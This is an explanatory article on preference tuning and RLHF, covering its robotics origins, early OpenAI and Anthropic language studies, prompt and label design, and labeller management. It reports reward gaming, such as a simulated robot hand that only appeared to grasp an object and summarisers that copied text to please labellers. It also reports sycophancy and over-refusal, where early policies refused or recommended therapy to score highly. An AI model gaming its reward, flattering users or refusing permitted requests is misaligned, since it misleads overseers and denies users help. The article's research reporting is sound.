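# Tuning language models on human preferences at scale

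## What preference tuning is and the first large studies

Preference tuning changes a language model's behaviour by training it on people's judgements of which of its responses are better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a second model to predict these judgements and then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that this approach could train simulated robots and game-playing agents. OpenAI and Anthropic applied it to language models between 2019 and 2022, and in 2026 it is one of several training stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant.

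### What a language model does before tuning

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce a sentence, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns grammar, facts and styles by predicting the next token in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web.

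The result, a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, a base model may follow a quiz question with another, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions in its training data usually come in lists. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attributed the problem to the training objective. Predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and making the model bigger does not by itself solve the problem.

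Post-training covers everything developers do to the model after this point, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a set of prompts (the text that users submit), and developers train the model to imitate these responses token by token, so that it learns to answer a prompt instead of continuing its text. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step.

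Imitation also has weaknesses, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes for summarization. The training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate careless examples along with good ones. Finally, the model continues a person's text during training but its own text in use, so it can produce text unlike anything in the examples and then have to continue from it.

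### Goals that are easier to judge than to write down

If a program could compute how good a response is, developers could train the model directly to raise that score. Researchers had tried this for summaries using ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. But ROUGE can give a low score to a faithful paraphrase and a high score to a misleading summary that reuses the right words. Stiennon and colleagues noted that critics had already faulted it for tracking human judgement poorly. This kind of scoring works even less well for answers to open questions, which may have no single reference answer.

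People can often judge answers that a program can't check. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two chatbots for the same request. A program has no correct poem to check them against, but a reader can still prefer one. Lambert argues more generally that people can say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human feedback to be most useful where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize".

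Lambert also has a serious objection to how RLHF uses these judgements. Fitting a score to people's choices assumes that each person has something like a stable ranking of responses, but people's preferences drift over time and depend on how someone frames the question. The score also combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into one number. So the judgements are still a proxy for what people want, though a better one than ROUGE.

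### One prompt, once through

Ouyang and colleagues give "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" as an example of what OpenAI's customers were asking for. Suppose developers want a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning to handle this kind of request better.

Preference tuning begins with sampling. A program picks each token according to probabilities, so running the model twice on the same prompt gives two different lists of suggestions. For example, the first list might contain five versions of "follow your passion", while the second suggests asking for a different project, talking to someone who changed roles, and three other things a person could do right away.

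A labeller then reads both lists and picks the second. A labeller is a person, paid or volunteering, who judges or writes responses, also called an annotator, rater, contractor or crowdworker in papers. The stored record, called a comparison, contains the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but not the reason for it. The labeller may have liked the concrete suggestions, the tone or just the greater length, and it takes many comparisons on other prompts to separate these.

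Next the developers train a reward model on the comparisons. The reward model (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model) takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Training adjusts it until the responses that labellers preferred tend to score higher than those they rejected. It usually starts as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a number, since judging a response takes much the same command of language as writing one. Once trained, it can score responses that no person has read.

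Reinforcement learning works by trial and error and needs far more trials than people could judge, so a reward model trained on human judgements scores the responses instead. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), a training run used two million responses, while the labellers supplied at most 60,000 judgements.

The next step trains the language model itself and involves no labellers. Researchers call the model the policy at this stage, using the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions. The policy writes a response to the career prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The early language studies used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

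A policy trained only to raise the reward model's score can drift towards text unlike anything the labellers compared, where the scores are unreliable. The score may then keep rising after people have stopped finding the responses better, which is called over-optimisation. To reduce this risk, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before tuning, called the reference model, and subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from that copy. They usually measure this distance by the KL divergence, which compares the two models' output probabilities and is expressed in nats.

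The cycle can then start again. The improved policy writes new lists, labellers compare them, and the developers train a new reward model on the larger set of comparisons. Teams vary in how much they repeat the cycle. Ouyang and colleagues described it as a loop, but most of their comparisons came from models whose only fine-tuning was supervised. Bai and colleagues ran it roughly weekly for about five weeks in the last phase of their project.

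Developers have since changed individual steps. In AI feedback, another model replaces the labeller. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### The origin in robots and video games

Before 2017, researchers had trained agents on human judgements, but mostly in small settings, in some of which they could describe what people wanted with a few hand-coded features. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can pay a person to watch all of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, addressed this problem with the reward model. Labellers gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

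The labeller saw two video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Contractors worked from a one- or two-sentence description and needed no knowledge of the algorithm. While labelling continued, the reward model trained on the growing set of answers, and the agent trained on the reward model's predictions.

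To test the method, the researchers used tasks that already had a programmed reward, hid that reward from the agent, and then measured how much of it the agent earned. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels each. Agents improved on most games and matched or beat ordinary training on some, but on Qbert the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

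The team also tested the method on a task with no programmed reward, teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to give. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post published with the paper, adds that staff spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand and got a less elegant backflip. This is a single demonstration, with feedback from the researchers themselves, but it illustrates more clearly than a benchmark would that behavior can be easier to judge than to specify.

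In the same project, the researchers ran into failures typical of the method. A simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth. In the game Pong, when the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

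### Four early studies on language

When the method is applied to language, the prompt replaces the situation in the game and the written response replaces the clip. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, including three of the 2017 authors, trained the company's language model GPT-2 on two kinds of task. One was continuing passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and the other was summarising news articles and Reddit posts. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues focused on the Reddit summaries, using larger models and supervising the labellers more closely.

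Ouyang and colleagues moved beyond a single task. They tuned GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, on prompts that customers typed into OpenAI's online test interface and prompts from the labellers, and named the result InstructGPT. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues had people hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. Some workers asked for help and picked the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, known as red-teaming, and picked the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues also skipped supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations, which is a usual step but not an essential one.

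| Study | Organisation | Model size (parameters) | Task | Human labels | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | OpenAI | 774 million (GPT-2) | Continuing text in a given style; summarising news and Reddit posts | 5,000 for style, up to 60,000 for summaries | Scale AI, a labelling company |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | OpenAI | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | Summarising Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons | Upwork (a freelancing site), Scale AI and Lionbridge |
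| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 (InstructGPT) | OpenAI | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | Following written instructions of many kinds | Rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts | About 40 contractors, through Upwork and Scale AI |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Anthropic | Up to 52 billion | Helpful and harmless dialogue | About 162,000 comparisons: 118,000 for helpfulness, 44,000 from red-teaming | Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks) and Upwork |

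Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The label counts can't be compared directly because they count different things. Ziegler's labellers chose the best of four responses, while Ouyang's ranked four to nine at a time. A ranking of four responses contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six.

All four studies are old by the field's standards, and their models are tiny or weak compared with current ones. They still matter because they describe their labelling in unusual detail. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of modern post-training, and notes that for very few open models have developers released both the human preference data and an account of how they gathered it.

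### Where preference tuning sits in 2026

In the early studies, human preference was the main reward for training the language model. It now shares that role with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* gives the common order of post-training as supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then verifiable rewards. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, or on rewards that follow a written marking scheme, a standard stage of post-training. Lambert distinguishes the two methods by whether a task has a right answer, with developers using preferences when it has none.

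Some developers therefore leave human preferences out of this stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program can unambiguously check responses to every prompt in the model's reinforcement-learning data, so the team did not need a reward model and avoided the noise it would add. That reasoning holds when every training task can be checked this way, but not for tasks such as giving career advice.

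Developers tend to train general-purpose models with both verifiable rewards and RLHF. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters that goes through supervised fine-tuning, verifiable rewards and RLHF. The company also trains separate specialist models, including an "alignment" specialist tuned by RLHF. It merges their skills into the final model by distillation, which trains one model to match another's output probabilities. In the first round of merging, the RLHF specialist was the teacher for 20% of the prompts, while the specialists in reasoning and agentic work (multi-step tasks with software tools) were the teachers for 60%. The RLHF specialist's share rose to 30% in the second round, which was partly meant to improve the quality of conversation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar merger of more than ten specialists.

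Verifiable rewards and rewards based on human preferences can work against each other. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model trained with verifiable rewards and then with RLHF on human preference data, including votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. The model can answer directly or reason in writing first. Running RLHF in both modes slightly raised some benchmark scores. But it damaged the model's instruction following so badly that the team could not fully recover the gains from the earlier stage, so they ran RLHF only in the reasoning mode.

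Developers who run an RLHF stage in 2026 do not necessarily hire labellers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, collects no new human judgements and uses a reward model that another group had released. It reuses prompts from the dialogue dataset that Anthropic published with the 2022 study, but does not train on that dataset's preference labels.

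## Choosing the prompts and the question labellers answer

Before labelling starts, developers choose the prompts the model will respond to and the question labellers will answer about its responses. The reward model gets no direct evidence about kinds of request missing from the prompts, and it can't learn a distinction that labellers had no way to record.

### Where the prompts come from

The easiest prompts to obtain come from text that already exists, such as the books, news articles and Reddit posts that Ziegler and colleagues used. Stiennon and colleagues started from about three million Reddit posts and kept 123,169. They left out forums that a general reader would struggle to follow. They kept only posts whose writers had summarised them in 24 to 48 tokens, so that length would sway the judgements less. They chose not to use a better-known collection of news articles because a model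 could do well on it just by copying. Labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the summary supplied with it.

Scraped text contains no requests, so the researchers choose the task and the model gets no practice at working out what a user wants. Ready-made collections of language tasks include instructions, but these differ from the ones people usually give. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two such collections, FLAN and T0. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, both models did slightly worse than one trained on the study's own set of about 13,000 demonstrations. The collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' prompts. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

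OpenAI had labellers write the first prompts, because people using the original GPT-3 rarely typed instructions. The labellers wrote three kinds. For plain prompts, they made up any tasks they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets marked positive or negative. For user-based prompts, they worked from the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. A separate labeller first turned those applications into vague task descriptions to keep the applicants anonymous.

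Prompts written by labellers cover what the labellers imagine people want. In the data for supervised fine-tuning, they were also longer than customers' prompts, averaging 437 tokens compared with 153, probably in part because of the worked examples they included.

Once an early InstructGPT model was available, customers supplied most of the prompts: about 80% of those for the reward model and all 31,144 for reinforcement learning. OpenAI took them only from its online test interface, where a notice told users that the company might train on what they typed. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and kept at most 200 per user to preserve variety. They also dropped training prompts that contained personal information. They split the data into training and test sets by user, so the test prompts came from people whose requests the model had never trained on.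 (An appendix to the paper gives both the limit and the split by organisation instead.)

Real prompts also have limited coverage. Those used by Ouyang and colleagues came from people trying out a developer tool, not from finished products built on the model, and about 96% were in English. The labellers also hadn't written these prompts themselves. They were asked to infer what the user meant and to skip prompts that were too unclear, but Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeller's reading could differ from the user's intention.

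Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, lists NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections as the largest recent releases of human preference data. One of them, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), takes its prompts from two public logs of people's conversations with chatbots. Of its 40,476 samples, 46% are general, 22% involve code, 20% are in languages other than English, and 12% concern science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The team filtered out unsafe prompts, so the data give a reward model little guidance on harmful requests. Old logs also reflect what users expected of chatbots at the time. The multilingual prompts date from before April 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect that people kept their requests simple because chatbots were weaker then, especially outside English.

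At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues had the same person write the prompts and judge the responses in a live conversation. Each conversation typically yielded about four comparisons. The labeller knows what the request meant, and the data include follow-up questions, which a set of single prompts would lack. But people paid to chat will mostly ask about things they know. Probably few of Anthropic's labellers had much programming experience, and the data contain hardly any code.

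Lambert raises another concern, inspired by the researcher John Schulman. People who judge answers to their own questions may reward sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Someone else could judge the answers, but that would make live conversation impractical, because the person asking the questions would have to wait for each choice before continuing.

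Reinforcement learning needs prompts but no new labels, so a language model can also write the prompts. Bai and colleagues showed a model about ten good human-written prompts at a time and had it write 369,000 more. They combined these with 137,000 prompts from their labelled data, after finding that training was about equally efficient on either set.

### What each form of answer can record

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The answer to a question with N options conveys at most log₂ N bits, which gives a rough way to compare question formats.

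| Format | Possible answers | Most it can convey (bits) | Pairs it puts in order | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of one response, 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 | None directly | Ziegler and colleagues, early version |
| Better of two | 2 | 1 | 1 | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Better of two, with six steps of strength or "neither valid" | 7 | 2.8 | 1 | Wang and colleagues |
| Better of two, with eight steps of strength | 8 | 3 | 1 | Bai and colleagues |
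| Best of four | 4 | 2 | 3 | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 | 6 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Ranking of nine | 362,880 | 18.5 | 36 | Ouyang and colleagues |

Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings and gave them up, although rating both responses in a pair could convey up to 6.6 bits, far more than a simple choice. Two good labellers could put responses in much the same order while using different parts of the scale. If scores bunched around values such as 7 and 8, a worker could pass the quality checks by, for example, always typing one of those numbers. Scores also drifted during training, because labellers adjusted their standards as the model's responses changed. Choosing between responses avoids most of these problems, because it does not depend on how a labeller uses the scale.

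Later evidence is more favourable to ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both five-point ratings and preferences for the same pairs of responses. They then tested reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. Training on helpfulness ratings gave a score of 93.0, while training on preferences gave 91.5, or 92.7 with more weight on strong preferences. These gaps are small. The labellers also scored a fixed dataset, so they did not face the changing model that caused drift in 2019. Still, the preferences recorded differences that the ratings missed, since labellers consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

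Asking how much better a response is gives more detail than a simple choice, but brings back some of the problems with ratings. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labellers from one company tended to call a response "better", while those from another gave more answers near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their workers differently, though the second company's labellers may also have had easier prompts. Bai and colleagues used the strength scale only to discard comparisons with the weakest preference, and counted all the others equally.

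The HelpSteer2-Preference team used a scale with no midpoint so that labellers had to choose between responses and look harder at small differences. Even so, the labellers' answers averaged about zero in 22% of samples, meaning they showed no clear overall preference, and the team left those samples out of training.

Showing more responses at once saves reading, because the labeller reads the prompt only once. Ziegler and colleagues chose best of four for this reason. But picking the best of four conveys at most half a bit per response read, the same as picking the better of two. A full ranking of nine can convey about two bits per response, but the labeller has to keep nine texts in mind. The 36 pairs in that ranking are also far from independent. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, the comparison of A with C adds nothing. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs into one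 dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they trained on all the pairs from a prompt together.

Whether people give better feedback on groups than on pairs is still uncertain. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten reinforcement-learning experts tried both a groupwise and a pairwise interface. With equal time spent giving feedback, the groupwise interface produced the better policy in seven of the ten cases, too few to rule out chance.

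The bit counts in the table are upper limits, and real answers convey much less. Suppose two responses are equally likely to be the better one, and a labeller picks correctly three times in four. The labeller's choice then conveys only about 0.19 bits. When a pair has an obvious winner, the choice conveys almost nothing because it is predictable. Developers can therefore get more information per label by choosing which pairs to ask about. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compares ways of doing this with picking pairs at random, and recommends one called Swiss InfoGain when the budget for labels is tight.

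### Judging helpfulness and harm separately

The question "Which response is better?" leaves labellers to weigh one quality against another. Ziegler and colleagues found this hard even when they did the labelling themselves, because each summary could be weak in a different way, such as accuracy, grammar or coverage. The qualities conflict more sharply when a user asks for something harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user asking how to become a serial killer, where a thorough answer is more helpful in the narrow sense but a refusal is less harmful.

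Ouyang and colleagues dealt with this by having labellers put helpfulness first when judging training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Bai and colleagues instead kept their helpfulness and red-teaming data separate, and trained reward models on different mixtures of the two, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on only one dataset did far worse than chance on the other, which means it had learned something close to the opposite of the missing criterion, for instance that complying is always better than refusing. Reward models trained on a mixture could do well on both, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions.

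Bai and colleagues came to regret having red-teamers pick the *more* harmful response at each turn. This helped them explore how badly the model could behave, but the conversation then continued from that response, so the data mainly showed what to avoid. After the first turn, the model never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like. It could easily score highly by refusing, and many early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team wanted the model to behave more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. They reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and advised others to have labellers pick the better response. However, in early trials, some workers got confused when they had to provoke harmful responses while choosing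 the harmless ones.

In Safe RLHF, labellers first mark each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then rank the same responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. To test whether separating the criteria helped, Dai and colleagues also had labellers give a single overall preference on responses from the first round. Labellers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness, but only 61.7% on the combined question. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the labels from the separate questions but less than 80% of those from the combined question.

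This is good evidence that separate questions are easier to answer consistently. The criteria still conflict, but now the developers have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. With a combined question, each labeller makes that decision without recording it.

Splitting the question further does not always help. The HelpSteer2 labellers rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model trained on all five ratings scored 92.4 on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0 scored by a model trained on helpfulness alone. Separate ratings may be more useful for diagnosis. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate finished summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and found that preference tuning had improved coverage the most.

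What people prefer can also differ from what helps them. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this using explanations of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The 1,819 participants gave 18,891 preferences between explanations and tended to choose the longer one. After RLHF on these preferences, the model often pointed to signs of human authorship even when an AI had written the text. Readers may like such an explanation, but it could lead them to the wrong answer.

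### Asking for reasons and corrections

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues suggested avoiding hard trade-offs by asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two labellers who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

Written reasons are easy to add to a comparison, and they help people understand the data, but training on them can make a model perform worse. HelpSteer2-Preference trained a model to write a labeller's reason before giving the verdict. That model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained on the verdict alone scored 90.0.

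In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected longer comments, and edits based on them, to train one model to criticise drafts and another to revise them. They argue that a low correctness score is too coarse for a response of thousands of words because it does not show where the mistakes are. Their labellers wrote two to ten sentences on each response, starting with a fixed phrase for how helpful it was. Other labellers then edited the response to address the comments. The team did not send responses for editing if most labellers had called them perfect, because there was nothing to fix, or unhelpful, because they needed a complete rewrite. They collected comments on 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461.

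Edits need checking as much as choices do. Early on, many editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the comments lengthened them by 33, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. Wang and colleagues had some of the bad edits redone, then trained a model on the pairs of bad and good versions to tell them apart.

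## Recruiting, instructing and managing labellers

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a summariser that mostly copied sentences from the text. Their labellers strongly preferred its output to human-written summaries, but the researchers had wanted a different kind of summary. OpenAI's next summarisation study changed how the company hired, taught and paid labellers, and its procedure influenced later work.

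### How a summariser learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues reached their labellers through Scale AI's software. Their program sent it each text with four summaries, and it returned the number of the summary a freelancer had picked. The team explained the task with a few lines of instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves. In the instructions for Reddit posts, a good summary was one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one included information that wasn't in the post. The instructions did not mention copying.

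Scale ran the quality control. It taught the task to a few trusted labellers and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these test questions with the real ones and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. The researchers needed answers fast because they were retraining the reward model while the policy learned, so Scale had to change its usual checks. The test questions used summaries from the untuned model, so the real questions began to look different from them as training changed the policy's writing.

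After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Three labellers then compared its summaries with human-written ones on 1,024 texts from each source, and the majority preferred the model's summary for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. The model was selective about what it copied, since it opened with the post's first three words 28% of the time overall but almost never when the post began with a word such as "hi" or "so". Even so, labellers slightly preferred summaries made by simply taking the first three sentences of the text.

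One of the two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offered is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The untuned model sometimes copied, and what it copied was true, so labellers who penalised inaccuracy ended up rewarding copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each source, they judged 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate. For a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. That model paraphrased, but it often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that made them false.

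However, this does not explain why labellers preferred copied text to summaries by people. The other explanation is that labellers mainly checked for copying because it is much faster to see whether a sentence appears in the post than to judge whether it captures the point. The researchers did not notice this, which they attribute partly to the speed of data collection.

For Reddit posts, results from the following year support the second explanation. Ziegler's labellers had preferred the first three sentences of a post to its human-written summary 97% of the time, but simple copying did poorly with the labellers trained by Stiennon and colleagues. The two teams filtered the posts differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but such a large reversal suggests that the two groups of labellers applied different standards. The explanation is weaker for news, where Stiennon's labellers also preferred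 an article's opening sentences. The researchers generally agreed when they checked those judgements, so many of the supplied news summaries may have been poor.

Labellers in the 2019 study had no way to alert the researchers when training went wrong. In one run, a coding error reversed the training signal, so the model learned to write whatever labellers would like least. Their instructions told them to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line.

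### Closer contact with labellers

Stiennon and colleagues, a team that included several of the 2019 researchers, first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labellers to do the same, and discussed the cases where they disagreed before writing instructions for a larger group.

The instructions list six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. According to the instructions, there are no firm rules for trading one quality against another, and labellers will learn how to do this through practice and feedback. Labellers also received an introduction to Reddit with a table of its slang. The published excerpt does not mention copying, so the practice and feedback may have mattered more than the wording of the instructions.

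New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers. It paid labellers by the hour, not per comparison, which removed the direct reward for rushing.

The researchers built their own labelling website, with space for labellers to explain a choice or raise a concern about the question. Labellers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they took each one to mean. They then read the post and chose between the summaries, marking their confidence on a nine-point scale. Someone who has already read the post can fill a gap in a summary without noticing, so reading the summaries first exposes ambiguities. It also makes the 2019 shortcut of looking for copied sentences harder,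 because labellers don't yet have the post to compare against.

The researchers stayed in contact with labellers throughout the project. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which let the team find disagreements and show them to the labellers involved. Labellers could ask for help and discuss hard comparisons in a chat room. The researchers also held office hours and sometimes talked through disagreements with individual labellers on video calls. They kept good labellers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

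By the end, labellers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The team changed so much at once that it is hard to say which steps produced this. Besides the better labelling, the starting model may also have reduced copying, because Stiennon and colleagues began with one that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. When Ziegler and colleagues started from such a model with their own labels, the tuned model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news. Dismissing weak labellers may have helped less than expected, since excluding labels from people who agreed less with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate.

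Such close supervision also teaches labellers to reproduce the researchers' taste. Stiennon and colleagues openly defined their goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". That standard is reasonable for summaries of Reddit posts, but harder to defend for questions about politics or morals.

### Screening tests and spot-checks

InstructGPT had to handle many kinds of request, some of them sensitive, so Ouyang and colleagues gave applicants a test with four parts:

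1. Applicants flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because it was violent, sexual or political. The researchers compared the flags with their own.
2. They ranked several responses to customers' prompts, and the researchers again measured agreement.
3. They wrote responses to sensitive prompts that needed careful handling, and the researchers scored these from 1 to 7.
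4. They stated the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The company could not legally hire by demographic group, and hoped that this question would give it a team with broad knowledge between them.

The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the first two parts and a score of 6 on the third. They used their own judgement to make the final choice from anonymised results, and hired about 40 contractors. The labellers received training, detailed instructions for each task and access to a shared chat room, much as in the summarisation study.

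OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation were far more detailed than the few lines it used in 2019. They defined helpful, truthful and harmless responses, with examples. Labellers were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, except that they should choose a much more helpful response if it was only slightly worse in the other respects and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to choose the response they would want from a customer assistant. The team also rewrote passages that proved confusing.

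It is unclear how much the screening test helped. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group through the same companies without testing them, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened labellers. This is good evidence that the model's advantage did not depend on the screened labellers' tastes, but it also means that screening made no visible difference to this result. The test may have mattered more for sensitive prompts, its main purpose. The second group also produced no training data, so the comparison does not show whether screening improved that data.

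Bai and colleagues at Anthropic took a much lighter approach. They invited workers in the United States who held Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, after informal checks suggested that the wider pool produced worse data. They then looked closely only at the 20 or so most prolific workers, who had supplied about 80% of the data. They judged these workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, without testing which responses they chose. They assumed that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also tend to be good judges of responses, and writing was quicker to check than judgement.

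Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though it told them that lying isn't helpful. It invited the approved workers to a chat channel, where they could report problems. When they pointed out that some models took longer to respond, the company raised their pay for those conversations. It also hired people through Upwork, where it could easily pay by the hour, and found that hourly pay helped it encourage very good conversations. But Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the total.

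The light approach is cheap to run and suits a task that developers do not want to define too narrowly. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return on the money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. But 20 people did most of the labelling, so the crowd was less varied than it looked. The Anthropic researchers also agreed with their workers less often than OpenAI's did with theirs. Some of that disagreement may be harmless, since two reasonable people can want different career advice. But some of it was error, and workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

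OpenAI's screening and training take more effort per labeller, and make most sense when developers have a definite standard in mind or when a careless judgement could do harm. Neither company tried both approaches on the same task, so their results don't show which gives better labels for the money.

OpenAI also asked its InstructGPT labellers what they thought of the job. Of the 19 who replied, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and none disagreed. All 19 were glad to have done the work. The survey was anonymous but voluntary, so less satisfied labellers may not have replied.

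### The move to experts

By 2026, companies were recruiting many people for their professional knowledge. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes doctors, lawyers and social workers on part-time contracts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They find this work through Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. For *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (The Verge and New York Magazine, March 2026), the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in the industry and found advertisements for chefs, archivists, private investigators and an expert in the humour of North American teenagers.

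Dzieza traces the shift to the unreliability of earlier chatbots, which had learned from people's ratings to sound clever but still couldn't be trusted with much professional work. Verifiable rewards could make them better at programming, but there is no simple test for whether a financial analysis is good. Developers therefore began paying professionals to write down what a good one should contain.

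Many experts therefore write a request, an ideal answer and a rubric, which is a detailed list of criteria for marking responses, as well as choosing between responses. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares this to designing the bar exam for lawyers. Other workers mark responses against the rubrics or rate real conversations with chatbots. Press reports rarely separate these jobs, so their descriptions cover the wider training-data industry as well as preference labelling.

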